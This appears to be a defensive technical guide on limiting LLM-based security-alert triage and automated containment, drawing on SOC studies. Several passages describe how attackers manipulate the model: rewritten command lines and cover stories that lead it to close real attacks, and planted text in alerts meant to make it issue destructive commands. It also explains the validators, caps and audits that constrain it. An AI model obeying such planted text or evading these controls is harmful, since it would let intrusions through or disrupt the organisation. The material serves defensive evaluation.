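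Suppose a team has 99 attack alerts and tolerates an error rate of 5%. It uses the 95th score as the threshold. If that score is 0.97, any new alert that the model gives at least a 3% chance of being an attack stays open. On average, the policy layer will close no more than 5% of attack alerts, however badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. In the example SOC, the team could set α to 9%, the limit its costs allow, if the method still closed 90% of harmless alerts. Stricter limits require more attack alerts. With an error rate of 1% and fewer than 99 attack alerts, position q lies beyond the end of the list and the method closes nothing.

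The class-conditional version matters because the ordinary version's guarantee holds only on average over all cases. In the example SOC, a method that left "attack" out of every set would be right 99% of the time. Singh and colleagues compared the two versions on 15 datasets, including card fraud, hospital records and lorry faults, but none from a SOC. The ordinary version sometimes included the correct label for less than 1% of the rare cases. The class-conditional version raised that share by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

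### How new attacks break the guarantee

The conformal guarantee assumes that new alerts and calibration alerts are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same population and shuffling them together would make no difference. An attacker who rewrites a command line until the model accepts it deliberately violates this assumption. In Canale's adaptive test, eight attempts at a cover story nearly doubled the share of attacks that flash-lite closed. Calibrating on the unaltered attacks would not have limited the errors on the rewritten ones.

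New types of attack can have the same effect without any deception. Canale trained a small model on labelled examples that left out ten types of attack. After one training pass, the model closed 10.6% of alerts from familiar types but 36.1% of alerts from the types it had not seen. After a second pass, the figures were 2.4% and 13.3%. A team that calibrated either model on familiar attacks would have underestimated its errors on new ones by a factor of three or more.

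Calibrated verdict probabilities and agreement rates have the same weakness, because a team can check them only against past alerts. Doku found a similar problem in film ratings, where viewers' tastes change over time. He used the number of past ratings as a measure of confidence. On later data, raising the confidence threshold went wrong as often as declining cases at random. Disagreement between models worked better but still failed in places. A separate classifier trained to recognise unusual cases also got worse. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks an unusual case above an ordinary one, fell from 0.71 to about 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

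A SOC that trusts a benign verdict because a rule has fired harmlessly 500 times on a server could miss an intrusion, since the count stays high after an intruder takes over the server.

Conformal prediction offers some protection against unfamiliar alerts, because an alert unlike anything in the calibration data can produce an empty set of labels and go to an analyst. But a new attack that looks like routine work can still receive the single label "harmless". Uncertainty measures therefore cannot replace the fixed limits on risk, asset and alert type, and should be applied only after them.

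### Failures that leave no usable verdict

Some alerts need an analyst because the process failed, regardless of the confidence level in the model's output. The policy layer can detect most of these failures without interpreting the model's answer.

| Failure | What code can check | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No complete answer arrived within the time limit | Treating silence as "benign" |
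| Malformed answer | The answer does not match the required format | Searching the text for a verdict |
| Refusal | The model or a guardrail declined the task | Discarding the alert as unprocessable |
| Truncated evidence | The prompt held fewer events or characters than the alert | Closing on the part that fitted |
| Missing data source | A query returned an error, or a source has stopped sending records | Recording "nothing found" |
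| Empty searches | Every query ran, but none returned a record | Counting the absence as evidence of harmless activity |

In each case the alert keeps the priority that the detection rules gave it. Lowering the priority would hide the alert, and moving every failure to the front of the queue would let a technical fault keep analysts from reaching alerts that are more suspicious. The policy layer may try again after a timeout or malformed answer. It should not try again after "malicious" or "needs review", because repeated attempts would eventually produce a "benign" answer for some attacks.

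Setting the token limit too low can cause many failures. In Canale's tests, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model tended to list every piece of evidence, and with a limit of 320 tokens it ran out of space on 62% of alerts. With 1,024 tokens, only 0.3% of its answers were invalid. After training, the rate was 1.7%. In the example SOC, analysts would receive 17 extra alerts a day at a rate of 1.7% and 620 at 62%.

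Truncation is harder to notice because the answer looks normal. Canale's first triage experiment gave the model at most 25 events per alert. For six of the 65 alerts that came from attacks, none of the attack's events fit within that limit, so the model could not have detected the attack from its prompt. The policy layer has a count of the events it left out, so it can refuse to close a truncated alert.

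A missing data source can also go unnoticed. When Canale removed the background on people and devices, flash-lite kept fewer attacks in the queue but left the same number of false positives, so analysts would have seen nothing unusual. Missing data can also add work, as when his detection stage raised 64% more false positives without the inventory that links people to their devices. A SOC should therefore count the records arriving from each source and suspend closures that depend on a source when its count drops sharply.

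Empty searches are the most common problem on the list. ALERT-BENCH records a rejected query and a query with no matches as different results, and a production system should do the same. A rejected query needs to be fixed, while a query with no matches may have been run in the wrong place. Tsegai and colleagues found that ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two empty results.

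Across the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH, 18.3% of investigations of harmless alerts and 18.8% of investigations of attack alerts ended in a dismissal with no records found. Such a dismissal therefore gave almost no information about whether the alert was an attack. In the example SOC, about 1% of alerts dismissed this way would be attacks, the same share as in the unsorted queue and ten times the cost limit.

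Sending every alert that has no records to analysts would take about 180 reviews a day, nearly all of their capacity of 200. It is better for the policy layer to run a fixed set of broader searches first, such as a search for everything the same sender did that day. Only alerts that still have no records would then go to an analyst.

### When the model goes offline

The alert ranking must keep working when the model is offline, because every alert the model would have read is then deferred to analysts. In the example SOC, a model that closes 894 of 1,000 alerts a day leaves analysts 106, well within their capacity of 200. If the model is offline for a whole day, analysts receive all 1,000 but can still read only 200. Those 200 will contain 2 attack alerts on average if analysts read in order of arrival, and 6 if they follow the detection rules' ranking.

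A shorter outage leaves a backlog. If alerts arrive evenly through the day, a four-hour outage adds about 149 alerts that the model would have closed. The team can review 94 extra alerts a day, so clearing the backlog by hand would take more than a day and a half. Once the model is back, it can triage the backlog under the normal policy, starting with the alerts that no analyst has opened. Nobody should close the backlog in bulk to get the dashboard back to normal.

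Canale studied overload at an earlier stage, where detectors receive more events than they can process. Queuing the events lost none of them but delayed detection by hours. Dropping events at random missed attacks in proportion to the share of events dropped. Setting aside the performance and tracing logs, which made up about 14% of events, had no measurable effect on detection. Analysts face a similar choice during an outage, and the team should decide in advance which alerts can wait.

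Fixed queries can keep closing cases during an outage, since they need no model. Switching automatically to a spare model is riskier, because models in the same position can lose very different numbers of cases, as Canale's local models did. A spare model needs its own tests and limits before it may close anything. Until then, it can help rank the backlog.

### Planning for the review load

Accuracy alone does not predict how much of a model's output people will need to review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a policy then determined which audits a clinician should check. Two systems had nearly the same accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach 76% with human help, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%.

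The second system presumably did better because its confidence predicted its errors better. At 1,000 alerts a day, the same gap would amount to 96 reviews. Chatrath and colleagues choose the policy that meets the target with the fewest reviews on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on unused cases. A target of 76% would be far too low for deciding which attacks to ignore, but the same procedure applies to triage.

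A small review load can also mean that a system is wrongly closing attack alerts. In ALERT-BENCH, the majority-vote approach sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, fewer than any other approach, and closed more than half of the attack alerts. AIDA sent more than twice as many alerts to analysts and closed far fewer attack alerts.

The average load must also stay well below capacity, because alerts arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one analyst and random arrivals, the average wait is u / (1 − u) times the length of an investigation, where u is the share of time the analyst is busy. If investigations take 75 minutes, alerts wait an average of 5 hours when the analyst is busy 80% of the time, and almost 24 hours at 95%. A real team shares its work and moves urgent alerts forward, so its waits will differ, but they also rise steeply as the team nears full capacity.

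The way the system ranks cases also affects how many attacks analysts find. In Canale's tests, a team that reviewed the ten highest-scoring cases each day found 46% of the attacks when risk scores spread between linked people and machines, and 21% when each person or machine kept a separate score. A team with time for ten cases a day may therefore gain more from better ranking than from a better model at the final step.

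### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from reading many false alarms. *99% False Positives* (2022), by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, is a qualitative study of how SOC analysts see their alarms, and Canale cites it for analysts' own account of the problem. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (2026), by Albanese, Ou and colleagues, draws on more than a decade of fieldwork in which researchers took jobs inside SOCs. The paper attributes fatigue and loss of satisfaction to repeating the same procedure for alerts that mostly turn out to be false.

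In the cost formula, fatigue raises h, the analysts' miss rate, for every alert in the queue. As an invented example, suppose analysts read 106 alerts a day, 7 of them from attacks, and miss 10% of those 7. They find 6.3 attacks a day on average. If a more cautious threshold sends them 200 alerts, 8 of them from attacks, and the longer queue raises their miss rate to 25%, they find only 6. A more cautious threshold can therefore reduce the number of attacks found. A team can measure its own h by putting copies of old attack alerts into the queue on quiet and busy days.

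### Deference to the model's verdict

An analyst may also miss an attack because the model has already labelled the alert harmless. If the analyst always accepts the model's wrong verdicts, h is 1 for exactly those alerts that the review should catch, and the review adds work without finding any errors.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* describes an assistant that Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built for a university SOC where students do the first triage. The assistant searches logs and outside databases, then drafts a report with a verdict. In a small experiment, two of the researchers worked as entry-level analysts and handled eight real tickets twice, once with the assistant and once without, alternating the order. The assistant saved time on seven of the eight tickets, and the researchers reported an average saving of about 40%.

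The order made a large difference. The table gives totals calculated from the published times.

| Order | Tickets | Without assistant | With assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without assistant first | 4 | 64 minutes | 28 minutes | 56% |
| With assistant first | 4 | 42 minutes | 40 minutes | 4% |
| All tickets | 8 | 105 minutes | 68 minutes | 36% |

A second attempt is faster because the analyst already knows the ticket, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing only first attempts is fairer. These took about 16 minutes on average without the assistant and 10 minutes with it, a saving of 37%, but the four tickets attempted with the assistant were different from the four attempted without it. The participants had also built the assistant, so they may have trusted it more, or checked it more carefully, than ordinary analysts would.

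When the assistant saves analysts time, the threshold for closing an alert should fall, because more alerts are now worth a person's time. For example, if the cost of a review drops from 20 dollars to 12.60, the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.063%. This holds only if analysts still catch as many attacks. If they save the time by accepting the draft verdict, h rises and the benefit shrinks or disappears.

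### Evidence before or after the verdict

Albanese and colleagues write that analysts do not blindly trust an AI agent but require evidence for what it suggests. They offer this as a model of good practice and did not measure whether analysts behave that way. That may depend on what the screen shows analysts first.

In one of Banstola and colleagues' examples, a computer had contacted a suspicious domain, and the assistant looked the domain up in VirusTotal, a service that checks addresses against many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged its network address. The assistant's report called the domain a confirmed control server for malware. Banstola and colleagues present the case as a success, and the conclusion may well be right. But an analyst who read the report first would take the 17 detections as confirmation, even though they might have called the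 domain only suspicious if they had seen the lookup first.

Showing analysts the model's verdict first saves time and helps when the verdict is right, but it can mislead them when the verdict is wrong. Suppose analysts receive ten attack alerts and would miss one attack unaided. The model labels seven correctly and three as harmless. With the verdict on screen, the analysts miss 2% of the seven and half of the three, so on average they miss about 1.6 attacks instead of 1. If the model had mislabeled only one of the ten, they would have missed about 0.7, fewer than without the verdict.

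The model's errors should be more common on deferred alerts, because these are the ones on which it was unsure or failed. That is a reason to show the analyst the evidence first and hide the model's verdict until they have recorded their own. The screen can still show why the alert was deferred, for example because a search failed or the prompt left out 40 events, so that the analyst knows what is missing without seeing a suggested answer.

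Having analysts record a verdict before they see the model's takes extra time, so a busy team might require it for only 20 randomly chosen alerts a day. The team could also use this sample to measure how much analysts defer to the model. Tsegai and colleagues counted how many verdicts a model changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, when it reviewed its own work. A SOC can keep the same two counts for analysts who change their verdicts after seeing the model's, using alerts whose true origin it knows.

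## Limiting the model's actions against live systems

Permission to escalate an alert does not imply permission to contain the attack it describes. A needless escalation takes an analyst a few minutes, so a policy layer can accept a model's proposals to raise priorities and ignore its other proposals. Containment has no similarly safe default, because errors in either direction can do harm and an attacker might want either one. An intruder may spread from a laptop that stays connected, and someone can't work if the response system cuts off their laptop by mistake.

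### What a needless containment costs

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, C the cost of containing something harmless, and D the damage that acting now prevents, compared with waiting for a person. Automatic containment is worthwhile when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives

p > C / (C + D)

Suppose acting at once on a real intrusion saves $5,000 on average. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, automatic isolation pays when the chance of an attack is above about 4%. If wrongly isolating the server that takes customers' orders costs $45,000, the chance must be above 90%. In the earlier cost example, sending an alert to an analyst was worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of an attack, so an alert can justify a review without justifying any action.

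D depends on how soon a person would act. It is small at noon with a full team and large if nobody will look until morning. As with closing alerts, p has to be a calibrated probability.

### A short list of intents

The design by Koutidis and colleagues, whose guardrail proxy screens the text going into the model, also restricts what comes out. The model never writes a command. Suppose it reads alerts about someone guessing passwords on a Linux server:

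1. The model picks an intent from a fixed list and supplies the argument, here "block IP" and the sender's address. The other intents are to kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the central manager has prepared.
2. The manager, a server that controls software agents on the company's computers, checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form. A "block IP" argument must look exactly like an internet address.
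3. The manager inserts the address into a fixed template for the server's operating system, which produces a firewall command.
4. Code checks that the command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that could start a second command. The agent on the server then runs it.

If planted text causes the model to return an address followed by a command to erase a folder, the second step rejects the answer. The manager also limits the number of actions per cycle and waits before repeating an action for the same rule and target. These limits slow an attacker who tries to trigger hundreds of actions.

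The list is short, but some of its actions are riskier than others. Quarantining a file is reversible, but deleting one may not be, and the script intent allows anything the prepared scripts can do. A stricter list would leave out deletion and give each script its own entry.

### What the live exercise found

Koutidis and colleagues ran three attacks against a working installation: guessing passwords, opening a reverse shell (a program on the victim's computer that connects out to the attacker and takes commands), and misusing a valid account.

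| Attack | Alerts | Actions the model proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 to block an address | Right action and right target |
| Reverse shell | 14 | 1 to kill a process | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 to block an address | Wrong action; none disabled the account |

The first row includes an alert with a planted instruction, but the instruction did not mislead the model. For the reverse shell, the model took its target from a field in the alert's metadata instead of using the process number in the log. Koutidis and colleagues say the validator would have blocked that command because the target was not in the required form. In the last attack, the model chose the network address, the most prominent item in the log.

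They conclude that the design contained both failures. It did contain the model's errors, but it would not have fully stopped the attacks. The reverse shell would have kept running, and the intruder could have used the stolen account again from another address.

The system also held all 41 actions for manual approval and ran none of them, so the exercise showed what the model proposes but did not test how those commands would affect a live computer. Each proposal arrived between 19 and 58 seconds after its alert.

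### A valid command against the wrong target

The validator checks the form of an argument, so it can't distinguish the address of the company's own mail server from an attacker's. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intent and argument remains open to attack.

Blocking an address can disconnect legitimate users even when the attack does come from that address. Suppose 300 employees working from home reach the company through a gateway that gives them all one address, and an intruder on one stolen laptop guesses passwords through it. Blocking the address stops the guessing but also disconnects the other 299 employees. Process numbers are also unreliable targets because operating systems reuse them, so the number in an alert may belong to another program by the time the command runs.

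The policy layer therefore has to identify the target. It can take the target from a record the attacker cannot write to, look it up in the company's asset register, and count how many people used it in the past day. For a process, it can compare the start time and the file's fingerprint with those in the alert. If any lookup fails, a person decides whether to allow the action.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a further check, in which the system first runs each containment command on a simulated copy of the network. The simulation is meant to reveal mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, but it can account only for dependencies that someone has recorded. If nobody noted that the warehouse's label printers rely on an old desktop computer, a command to isolate that computer will pass the check.

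### Faster containment of fewer attacks

Canale compared automatic and human containment by feeding a triage model's verdicts on 73 simulated attacks into a response simulator. The automatic policy isolated the person or machine at once if the verdict was "malicious" with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the verdict was "benign", and sent everything else to an analyst.

| | Analyst reviews every alert | Automatic policy |
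|---|---|---|
| Attack cases contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | none | 16 |
| Automatic actions against harmless activity | none | 2 per day |

The automatic policy was about three times as fast on the cases it contained, but it contained barely half as many. The policy also let the model close alerts, and those closures probably caused much of the drop. A SOC could let a model contain some attacks while analysts still read every alert it does not act on. That would save analysts fewer reviews, and Canale did not test it.

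Two wrongful actions out of 16 is 12.5%, far above the one or two percent that Slankamenac thought a business might accept. Canale's example of a wrongful action is isolating an engineer during an incident, when engineers are especially needed. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 left 14 actions a day, of which 1.3, or about 9%, were wrongful, so most of the actions it prevented were correct.

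The share of correct isolations would be much lower at a realistic rate of attack. Suppose Canale's simulated company faced one attack a week instead of about 49 a day, while harmless activity still triggered two wrongful isolations a day. Each week the system would make 14 wrongful isolations and at most one correct one, so an isolation would have at most a 7% chance of being right. By the formula above, isolating laptops could still be worthwhile, though employees might not put up with it for long, but isolating the order server clearly would not be.

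### Attackers who provoke containment

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker could disrupt a business by producing activity that a detection system will rate as a near-certain attack, so that automatic containment locks out the company's own staff. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez tried this against Microsoft Defender in a small test network. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could then get into the domain (the group of accounts and computers that the administrator manages).

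This is a student paper on a network of 18 accounts, and a larger company would have more administrators and perhaps better settings. But Enriquez did simulate an intruder at work on those accounts, so the detections were not false alarms in the usual sense, and a more accurate detector would not have helped. The system lacked a limit on the total effect of many individually reasonable actions.

Enriquez also describes an incident from 2025. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that software had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

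Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the paper, and that customers should leave automatic disruption on and exclude particular users or devices where they need to. However, Microsoft warns in its documentation that exclusions can weaken protection against sophisticated attacks. Microsoft (2026) describes a case in which an attacker had obtained credentials for several high-privilege accounts and begun moving through the network when Defender contained five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of authentication attempts. If a company exempts every administrator from containment, it gives intruders a good reason to steal an administrator's account.

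Milder actions avoid some of this dilemma. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks recommends reducing an account's privileges or asking for another authentication step while analysts investigate. For critical servers, Microsoft describes partial containment, which keeps key network functions running.

### One rule for a laptop, an administrator and a controller

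The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) divides an agent's permitted repairs into low-risk actions, which have a well-tested rollback procedure, and high-risk ones, such as broad policy changes. Each organisation has to decide which actions belong in each group. *SENTINEL-RL* likewise allows only reversible actions without human approval, and it requires the agent to write a reversal script for each. A script that the team wrote and tested beforehand would be safer than one the agent has just written.

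Reversibility is not enough by itself. Enabling an account again takes one click, unless the only person who could click has also lost access. *SENTINEL-RL* counts cutting off a live session as reversible, though the user may lose unsaved work. A usable rule also has to consider how many systems an action affects, how long it lasts and whether the target is protected. The policy layer acts without approval only if all of these hold:

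- The team has tested the reversal, and it does not depend on the thing being contained.
- The action affects one ordinary device or account, counting whatever depends on it.
- The action ends at a set time unless a person extends it.
- The target is in the asset register and not on the protected list.
- The number of automatic actions in the past hour is below a cap.

Applied to three cases, the rule gives these permissions:

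| | Isolate an employee's laptop | Disable an administrator's account | Stop an industrial controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, if the laptop keeps its link to the security tools | Yes, if another administrator still has access | The controller restarts, but the physical process may not recover |
| What it affects | One person | Every system the account manages | A production line, and perhaps people near it |
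| Time limit | Until staff can review it | Until a second administrator reviews it | None that makes it safe |
| Protected? | No, unless listed | Yes | Yes |
| Model's authority | May trigger isolation within the cap | May trigger a fresh second-factor check; a person approves disabling | May alert the plant's operators; has no command to stop anything |

The time limit on the laptop's isolation has to be longer than the longest time the team might take to respond. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Microsoft's isolation ends automatically after a set period. If that period were one hour, a laptop isolated at 02:10 would rejoin the network at 03:10, possibly with the intruder still on it and before anyone had looked.

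The policy layer should refuse any action that would leave fewer than two working administrator accounts, even if an analyst approves it. The company can also keep an emergency account that the response system has no permission to disable, and set an alarm to go off whenever someone uses it. A second-factor check will not stop an intruder who has both the administrator's password and phone, so the model's proposal must still go to the on-call analyst.

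Industrial controllers run machinery such as pumps and furnaces. Koutidis and colleagues note that a wrong action there can disconnect a sensor or trip a relay, and that guidance from the US standards body NIST restricts automatic containment in such systems to actions that operators have vetted. They argue that their closed list suits this setting, but they tested it only on ordinary computers and web logs. Until someone tests it on real industrial equipment, the list for a plant should contain no command that changes a controller. Unlike the plant's operators, a SOC analyst usually does not know whether a furnace can stop safely at a given moment.

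### Acting at night

The best argument for automatic containment is that attackers also strike outside office hours. In one attack that Microsoft describes, intruders tried to encrypt computers over the network about half an hour after their activity began. Defender had already contained the account they were using, and the computers it managed were not encrypted. Half an hour is close to the median time that Canale's simulated analysts needed, and an analyst woken at night may well take longer. SentinelOne makes the same argument to Help Net Security, adding that its system investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts in one weekend.

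According to Microsoft's timeline of an attack on a laptop or desktop at QNET, a direct-selling company, Defender isolated the device 128 seconds after the first detection. Correlating the alerts and reaching a decision took 102 of those seconds. The user had opened the malicious file earlier, between 08:30 and 09:22, so the 128 seconds do not include the time between infection and detection. Microsoft says it holds these decisions to 99% precision, meaning that about one isolation in 100 would be wrong. It does not explain how it measured this figure, which also does not count attacks that the system failed to contain.

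The harm from a mistake also changes at night. The owner of an isolated laptop is probably asleep, so C is close to zero, while D is at its highest. But C is higher for a server that runs the nightly backup, and some of the strangest legitimate activity, such as emergency repairs, also happens at night.

A SOC could allow automatic isolation of laptops outside office hours and require approval during the day. Automatic isolation should require evidence from at least two detectors, based on records the attacker cannot write to. If that evidence is enough on its own, an ordinary playbook can isolate the laptop without a model. If the model's verdict is also required, an attacker may prevent isolation by giving the model a false, innocent explanation for the activity, so the system must page the on-call analyst whenever the model's verdict conflicts with the detectors' evidence.

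In either case, someone must be on call with permission to release the device and a way to do it from home. When the cap is reached, the system should call that person instead of isolating more laptops. A real outbreak could spread before they respond, but the cap keeps an attacker from using the system to shut down the whole company. The message should state that software isolated the laptop, when, and on what evidence, so that the analyst does not mistake the company's own response for the attack.

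## Testing the limits before and after deployment

A team can prove that some limits work but can only estimate how well others do. Ordinary code determines whether the case system rejects a forbidden request, so an engineer can test every such request. The team has to estimate statistically how many attacks the model will miss while acting within its remaining authority, and the answer can change with the model, the logs or the attackers. It makes sense to test the case system first, because those tests take less effort and can reveal a faulty design before the team starts the statistical ones.

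### Requesting every forbidden action

In the first test, an engineer replaces the model with a short program that returns the worst possible answers, then checks what happens to the alert. For the accountant's suspicious sign-in, the program would send requests to close the alert, lower its severity, merge it into a closed case and write an exception for her account. Every request should fail, the alert should keep its place in the queue, and the append-only log should contain each request and its refusal.

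The engineer then sends the same requests directly to the case system, using the model's own credentials. If one succeeds, the limit exists only in the policy layer, and a model that finds another route to the case system can bypass it.

If the policy permits some closures, the tests should cover both sides of each limit. In Canale's pipeline, for example, a "benign" verdict must not close an alert with a risk of 0.90, even at a stated confidence of 1.0, but it may close one with a risk of 0.89 at a confidence of 0.90. Other useful inputs are an answer that stops halfway, a verdict copied from a user agent, and a computer that is missing from the asset register. For containment, the program can request 200 isolations in a minute on a test network to check whether the cap holds.

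These tests take seconds, so the team can repeat them before every change to the policy layer, the case system or the service accounts. Deployment should stop if any forbidden request succeeds.

### Running the model without effect

Next, the model reads live alerts while the policy layer records the actions it would have taken but changes nothing. Analysts work as before and do not see the model's output. This test shows how often the model times out, how many alerts it would close and where it disagrees with the analysts. In the example SOC, analysts read 6 attack alerts a day. A model that would close 30% of them produces about 25 disagreements in two weeks, enough to study one by one.

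The trial provides no information about the 4 daily attack alerts that no analyst reads. Analysts also make mistakes, so a second analyst should judge each disagreement without knowing which verdict came from the model. The trial should last long enough to include some unusual weeks. In Canale's simulation, a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised one detection method's false positives from 30 to 35 a day.

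Vendors often recommend a different start. According to Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), a vendor's article, most teams begin with the AI recommending actions for analysts to approve. They then let it act alone on certain categories of alert as its record of accurate conclusions grows. Going category by category is sensible, but the record is weak evidence that the AI can safely act alone. Analysts may just agree with the recommendations they see, and a high share of correct closures can hide many attacks the AI closed by mistake.

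### Replaying known attacks

Real attacks are too rare for a live trial to measure losses well, so the team also has to replay recorded ones. Tsegai and colleagues offer a good template. They fed recorded logs into a working SIEM in their original order, preserving the timestamps and computer names so that the model's searches would work, and kept the correct answers where the model could not search for them. In a replay like this, the detection rules raise the alerts, so the team tests detection, policy and model together, whereas pasting finished alerts into a prompt would test only the model.

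The team should choose its thresholds on one set of attacks and test them unchanged on another. Canale set detection thresholds to allow ten false positives a day on three simulated periods, then applied them to seven more periods at the same simulated company that differed only in the simulation's random details. In those seven, the detection stage of his recommended pipeline averaged 11.0 false positives a day, and it exceeded ten in four of them.

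A replay can also run every night. Canale's version compares a newly simulated period with ten reference periods and fails if any measure is more than three standard deviations worse than the reference average. This would catch a broken log feed but might miss a slow decline. For example, one detector found a 0.76 ± 0.04 share of attacks in the reference periods. If 0.04 is the standard deviation, the detector would still pass at 0.64. A nightly test of a model should also count lost cases, because a model with good detection scores can still close cases wrongly.

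### Attack types absent from tuning

Replaying familiar attacks shows how well the system handles attacks its designers had in mind. To test how well his detection rules handled other attacks, Canale tuned them on 16 types of attack and then wrote ten more types.

| Simulated periods | Familiar types detected | Types absent from tuning detected |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 113 of 128 (88%) | 14 of 81 (17%) |
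| Three later ones | 112 of 133 (84%) | 16 of 83 (19%) |

This failure mostly occurs in detection, before alerts reach the model. In the first three periods, 67 of the 81 unfamiliar attacks never produced an alert, and adding Gemini 4 at the end changed neither count. In the later periods, the detection stage missed 88 attacks of all types, while Gemini 4 lost four. No limit on the model can fix this, because the model receives only alerts. The SOC would miss the same 67 attacks with escalate-only authority or with no model.

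Tuning is probably only part of the explanation. The ten later types include three kinds of bulk data movement that each leave traces in a single log, and none of the detectors with a manageable number of alerts covered them. Canale then added checks that compare data volume with what is normal for that account, table and hour, or for that transfer between sites. In separate simulations, these checks found 29 of 39 such attacks without adding false positives.

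New detection rules are the right repair, but Canale wrote these after seeing the gap, so the 29 no longer measure performance on unfamiliar attacks. After each repair, the team needs new attack types to replace the ones the rules now cover, preferably written by someone who does not tune the rules. Test results should list attacks that raised no alert separately from those the model lost, since different people have to fix them.

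### An adaptive tester with a fixed budget

In the last test before deployment, a person or a second model rewrites the attacker's text, sees the verdict and tries again. The team should give the tester the same editable fields, feedback and number of attempts for each version of the system. Otherwise it cannot compare the versions, because more attempts usually mean more successful attacks, as they did against flash-lite.

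The tester should get clearer feedback than a real attacker would, because a real attacker may have practised elsewhere. The tester should also be free to change the timing of an attack and how often the attack triggers each rule.

Each attack also needs several runs without added text. Otherwise the tester may attribute to that text a change of verdict it didn't cause, like the one Gemini 4 made on an unaltered attack when Canale tested the complete pipeline.

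The model calls for that test cost $0.79, so the main expense of a larger test would be preparing more attacks. The seven attacks that his attacker targeted are far too few.

### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose a system loses a share p of detected attacks, and each attack is independent of the others. The chance that it loses none of n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

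p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With zero losses in 300 attacks, we can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 1%. With zero losses in 25 attacks, that upper limit rises to about 11%, and with zero in seven, to 35%.

A single loss makes the test considerably longer.

| Attacks lost in the test | Attacks needed to show a loss rate below 5% | Attacks needed to show a loss rate below 1% |
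|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 299 attacks, one succeeds, and it then runs more attacks until the result looks acceptable, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Canale's results show why a small test with no failures should be interpreted cautiously. In the first three periods, Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%. Across all 127 detected attacks, most of which the policy protected, the upper bound for the whole pipeline was 2.3%. In the next three periods, the pipeline lost four of 128, or 3.1%. The two results are compatible with one underlying rate, and the first did not rule out the second.

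The sample size also depends on whether the team is testing the whole pipeline or the model alone. To show that the pipeline loses fewer than 1% of detected attacks, the team needs about 300 of them. To show the same for the model, it needs 300 attacks that depend on the model's verdict. Only about one in five detected attacks did in Canale's pipeline, so the team would need about 1,500 detected attacks to get 300 that do.

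Published tests are much smaller. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which evaluates language models on security incidents, tests triage on two sets of alerts, one containing 50 genuine attack alerts and the other 5. Even with a perfect score, the true miss rate could still be about 6% based on the larger set and 45% based on the smaller.

Those figures also assume that the alerts are independent. The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH all come from one campaign, which Tsegai and colleagues chose from a collection of eight. Even losing none of the eight campaigns would be consistent with a loss rate of 31%. A team also cannot get 300 independent attacks by replaying one attack with 300 different network addresses, because a model that misjudges one copy will probably misjudge the others.

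Few SOCs have recordings of 300 different attacks. A team with fewer can still run the test, report the weaker bound, and give the model authority over fewer types of alert.

### Random audits and seeded attacks

After deployment, the team has to keep measuring. In a random audit, analysts reread a random sample of the alerts the model closed. In the example SOC, the model closes 894 alerts a day, 3 of them from attacks. Auditing 5% means rereading about 45 alerts a day, which takes nearly four hours at five minutes each. On average, the audit finds about one closed attack alert a week, and about a third of weeks will produce none.

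At the 0.1% limit from the earlier cost example, the model would close about 0.9 attack alerts a day, and the audit would find one roughly every three weeks. Finding one a week therefore suggests that the model is closing attack alerts at about three times the limit.

Suppose the team withdraws the model's permission after four finds in four weeks. A model exactly at the limit would trigger this rule in about 4% of four-week periods. The example model, which exceeds the limit more than threefold, would trigger it in only about 60% of them, and by then it would have closed 84 attack alerts.

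The team can get a faster answer by seeding the live queue with recorded or simulated attacks and checking which ones the model closes. If it seeds five a day and each raises one alert, there will be 35 seeded alerts in a week. The cost limit allowed the model to close about 9% of attack alerts, or about 3 of the 35. The example model would close 10 or 11. If the team withdraws a model's permission when it closes seven seeded alerts in a week, a model at the limit would lose permission by chance in about 3% of weeks, and the example model would lose it in over 90%.

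| | Random audit | Seeded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Work per week | About 313 closures to reread | 35 attacks to prepare, plus reading those the model leaves open |
| How the team knows the truth | A reviewer's judgement | The team staged the attack |
| Chance of catching the example model | About 60% in four weeks | Over 90% in one week |
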